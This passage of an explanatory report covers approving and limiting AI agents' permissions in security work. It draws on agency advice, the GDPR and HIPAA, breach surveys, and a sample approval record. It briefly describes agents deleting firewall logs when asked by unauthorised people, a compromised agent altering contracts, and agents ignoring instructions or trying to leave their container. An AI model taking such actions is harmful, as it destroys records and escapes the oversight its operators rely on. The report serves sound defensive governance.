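The approver should therefore work outside the team's reporting line. An outside approver, such as a head of sales, needs to know whose records the agent can open, whether it can change them and when the access ends. Security staff can fairly object that a head of sales can't judge whether a search needs the full history of a code repository, but the approver doesn't have to make that technical judgment. The request isn't ready until the team can answer the approver's questions in plain language. The platform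 team can then check the answers against the settings.

Some investigations have to stay secret from the usual approvers. If the security team suspects that an employee has been selling customer data, that employee could be the data owner or the platform administrator. The company can name a substitute approver in advance, such as its chief lawyer, and tell the usual approvers afterwards.

A ten-person company may have one engineer who writes the code, runs the servers and handles security. It can't separate these duties, so it has to rely more on limits that one person can't remove immediately, such as delayed deletion at the hosting provider or a backup whose password the founder keeps. An outside specialist could also review the arrangement once or twice a year. These measures provide less protection than a second approver for each request, but a small company can afford them.

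### What six cyber agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced it with the National Security Agency and the other countries' cyber centres.

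The agencies advise organisations to adopt agents without ever granting them "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Organisations should expand agents' access and autonomy in phases and reduce them after failures. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need prior human approval. The agencies' examples of such actions include deleting critical records.

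Several of their invented examples concern approvals that were too broad or too old. In one, an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it first installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. A review six months after installation might have found that the agent no longer needed much of its access.

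In another example, an agent installs security updates on the company's devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this no matter who asks. An approval should therefore name the people who may give the agent tasks. Otherwise, a junior employee can use the agent to do things their own account doesn't allow.

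The agencies don't mention an exception for security teams. Read literally, their advice rules out the proposal, since full permissions are broad by definition and customer data is usually sensitive. It would also rule out much ordinary security work, because even a company's list of unfixed weaknesses is sensitive. The Australian Signals Directorate evidently doesn't intend that, since its *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), published the same month, encourages defenders to use AI to examine source code, network records and staff permissions.

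One of its examples comes close to an exception. An attack-testing team gives an AI model "relatively broad permissions" to study the organisation's system design, who can access what, and known weaknesses. The model finds that several minor flaws would together let an intruder take over more important accounts. But the model only analyses this information, and the example doesn't involve customers' records or permission to change anything. Elsewhere, the agency recommends minimal privileges and a person's approval for high-impact or state-changing actions. It would let AI act alone only where the action is narrow, approved beforehand and reversible.

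Together, the two documents leave room for a security team's agent to read widely when the task requires it. They don't support giving it bypass mode, open network access and a password that can change customer records. An agent that revokes keys from a prepared list would fit the Australian advice reasonably well, since the team has approved the action in advance and can issue new keys.

The agency repeated its advice after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026), the agency said in July that agents could greatly strengthen defenders. It still advised defenders to start with lower-risk uses and give agents only the permissions their approved tasks need, and it didn't relax either recommendation for security specialists. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar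 advice.

Asian authorities have reached similar conclusions. Singapore's framework for AI agents asks organisations to require a person's approval at set points, including before high-stakes or irreversible actions. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends that agents not use administrator privileges. None of this advice is binding on ordinary companies, but a company that gave an agent unrestricted access and then lost its customers' data would find it hard to claim it had not been warned.

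### How responsibility divides between companies

A company that deploys an agent can approve only the settings that its suppliers offer. The agent's developer has to support narrow permissions and build a stop control that the agent can't disable. The company decides which data the agent may open and which actions need approval. The cloud platform provides isolated environments for running the agent and enforces the rights attached to each credential.

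These duties depend on one another. A careful approver at PocketOS could have moved the token out of the agent's reach, but couldn't have replaced it with one limited to managing domains, because Railway didn't offer such tokens.

A company that runs open-source software or an agent built on a bare model has to do more of the work itself, because there may be no supplier to isolate the agent or issue its credentials. This includes security teams that run their own models to avoid refusals. They take on much of the developer's job as well as the user's, so they should state in their approval request who will do the developer's part.

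Approvals also depend on each agent having its own identity, because otherwise nobody can check whether it stayed within its approved limits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a standards initiative for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre is studying how a system should establish which agent is acting (identification), verify this (authentication), and look up what it may do and on whose behalf (authorisation). Common standards would let a database, a cloud platform and an agent from three suppliers recognise the same approval, but each company would still have to decide who should give it.

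### What the law already requires

Privacy law applies to an agent's access even where it doesn't mention agents. Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and it is responsible whether an employee or an agent opens the records. Five GDPR articles apply directly to the agent's configuration.

Under Article 5, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. It must limit the data to what those purposes require, keep it secure and be able to show that it has done so. A company that gives an agent 200,000 records to resolve one customer's complaint would find it hard to explain why the other customers' data was necessary. A written approval of the agent's configuration is useful evidence of compliance if the actual settings match it.

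Article 25 extends this to the design of systems and their defaults. By default, the company must process only the data needed for each purpose, which limits both the amount of data and the number of people who can access it. The company keeps this duty even when a vendor sets the defaults. If an agent can read the whole customer table unless someone restricts its account, its default access is probably too broad.

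Article 28 covers suppliers that process data on the company's behalf, which will often include the model's provider. The company may use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees, under a contract that limits them to the company's documented instructions. Suppliers also need the company's authorisation before they pass the work to another supplier. An employee who connects an agent to customer records from a personal account may bypass these requirements without changing any security settings.

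Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that matches the risk, including the risk of accidental destruction. The measures it lists for companies to take where appropriate include regular testing of safeguards and the ability to restore data promptly. The GDPR also counts the accidental loss of personal data as a breach, so an agent that deletes customer records can cause a breach even if no outsider ever reads them.

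Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to write an assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, particularly where it uses new technology. The assessment describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. The company must seek its data protection officer's advice if it has one. Giving an agent unattended access to many customers' health or financial records would very likely require an assessment, though not every agent needs one. The company must review the assessment when the risk changes.

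The GDPR has no exemption for security teams. One of its recitals, the notes that explain the articles, lists network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. A security team can rely on this to trace an intruder through login records. Standing access to every customer's address in case of a future intrusion would be much harder to justify.

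American law is less uniform, but the health-privacy rules issued under HIPAA include a "minimum necessary" standard, which requires hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to what the purpose requires. They must identify which staff need access, to what kinds of information and under what conditions. They can't use a patient's entire medical record unless they can specifically justify it. The standard doesn't apply to some uses, such as a doctor's request for information to treat a patient, but it has no general exemption for security work.

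HIPAA thus accepts access by role, but the role only sets who may have access and to what. A hospital that gave its security department's agent every patient's record would still have to show that the department's work needed them all. Anthropic publishes a fuller sample policy for organisations under HIPAA, with a sandbox, a list of approved network addresses, protection for credentials and limits on stored data. It is a useful starting point, but Anthropic can't know which records a particular hospital's task requires.

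### How often companies require approval

Survey evidence suggests that many companies lack the arrangements needed for these decisions. IBM's 2026 study covered 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches, which the law firm Alston & Bird dates between March 2025 and February 2026. Only 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data, and fewer than half were actively securing the accounts that software and agents use.

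About one in five organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. This doesn't prove that the missing controls caused the breaches, because every organisation in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, leaving no unharmed group to compare them with. Investigators may also be more likely to call a control inadequate after an attack has succeeded. The 40% figure is firmer evidence of how common the gap is, at least among companies that have had a breach.

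Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that only 38% of organisations in the study said in 2026 that they required IT department approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45% a year earlier. The study also found that 68% had no governance for managing AI or detecting unauthorised use, and only 19% coordinated their governance and security teams.

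The 38% may overstate how common approval is. The comparable figure in the previous year's study seems to have counted only companies that already had AI governance policies, according to American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*. If IBM used the same base in 2026, the 38% would apply only to the 32% of organisations with such policies, or about 12% of all the organisations. The question also concerned whether a company could deploy AI at all. An organisation could require approval to buy an agent and still let each developer choose its permissions.

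Half of the breached organisations in IBM's report had deployed AI agents to look for threats or respond to them, so security teams already use agents widely. But few companies coordinate the people who would have to approve and check that use. IBM doesn't report what permissions the agents had.

Approval also doesn't cover agents the company doesn't know about. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had found unknown agents in their systems. Token Security commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, a company should list its existing agents before it designs an approval form for new ones. It should start with the accounts and access tokens recently used to open customer data.

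### An approval record for one request

Suppose a security team wants an agent to search the company's 400 code repositories for leaked passwords every Sunday night. The team asks for bypass mode, an administrator's credential for the code-hosting service, unrestricted network access and no end date.

The platform engineer points out that the credential could delete all 400 repositories, although the agent only needs to read copies. A short fixed program can make the copies before each run, so the agent never has to sign in to the code-hosting service. The head of engineering, who owns the code, knows that 12 repositories contain exported customer orders. Those orders belong to the head of customer operations, who doesn't want them sent to the model's provider. The team agrees to search these 12 with an ordinary scanning program on the company's own computers and leave the other 388 to the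 agent.

The privacy officer asks what happens if the agent finds customer data in one of the others. The team will tell the agent to stop reading such a file and report where it is. The agent may not follow this instruction, and even if it does, the provider may already have received part of the file. So the officer checks that the provider's contract covers customer data, and the head of customer operations accepts the remaining risk in writing. The engineers also notice that a report full of working passwords would be a target for theft, so a fixed program will remove all but the last four characters of each password before saving the report.

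| Item | What the company approves |
| :--- | :--- |
| Task | Find leaked passwords in source code and its history, and report their location |
| Who may instruct the agent | Two named security engineers |
| Data | Read-only copies of 388 repositories, with the 12 known to hold customer orders excluded |
| Mode | Bypass mode, only inside a container that the company destroys after each run |
| Credentials | None for the code-hosting service, databases or cloud accounts, and a separate key for the model that works only in this container |
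| Network | The model's provider only |
| Output | A report that staff on a short list can open, with most of each password removed |
| Logs | Sent to the platform team, which can stop the run |
| Approvers | Head of engineering for the code, head of customer operations for any customer data the agent comes across, platform engineer for the settings |
| Advice recorded | Privacy officer |
| Expiry | After 13 weekly runs |

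The team can run its search on Sunday night without having to approve any prompts. The search doesn't require full permissions, and the team doesn't get them. If the agent misbehaves, it can fill the report with errors or send the provider text that the provider is already allowed to process under its contract. The approvals might take two days to arrange the first time, but they cover three months of searches.

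The company should review the record before it expires if anyone wants to change the agent's mode, credentials, network or tools, or to let more people give it tasks. It should also review the record if someone finds customer data in another repository, the provider changes its terms, or the agent tries to leave its container. If the team later wants to use the agent for a purpose beyond the original search, such as testing whether the passwords work, it needs to make a new request.

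Software updates are harder to handle because agent makers release them almost daily, too often to hold a meeting about each one. The platform team can keep the agent on a fixed version and update it once a month, or sooner if an update fixes a security flaw. After each update, the team runs a short test inside the container, attempting to change a copied file, open a folder outside the approved copies and contact an unapproved address. The approval stands if all three attempts fail. If any succeeds, the Sunday searches stop until the team finds out why.
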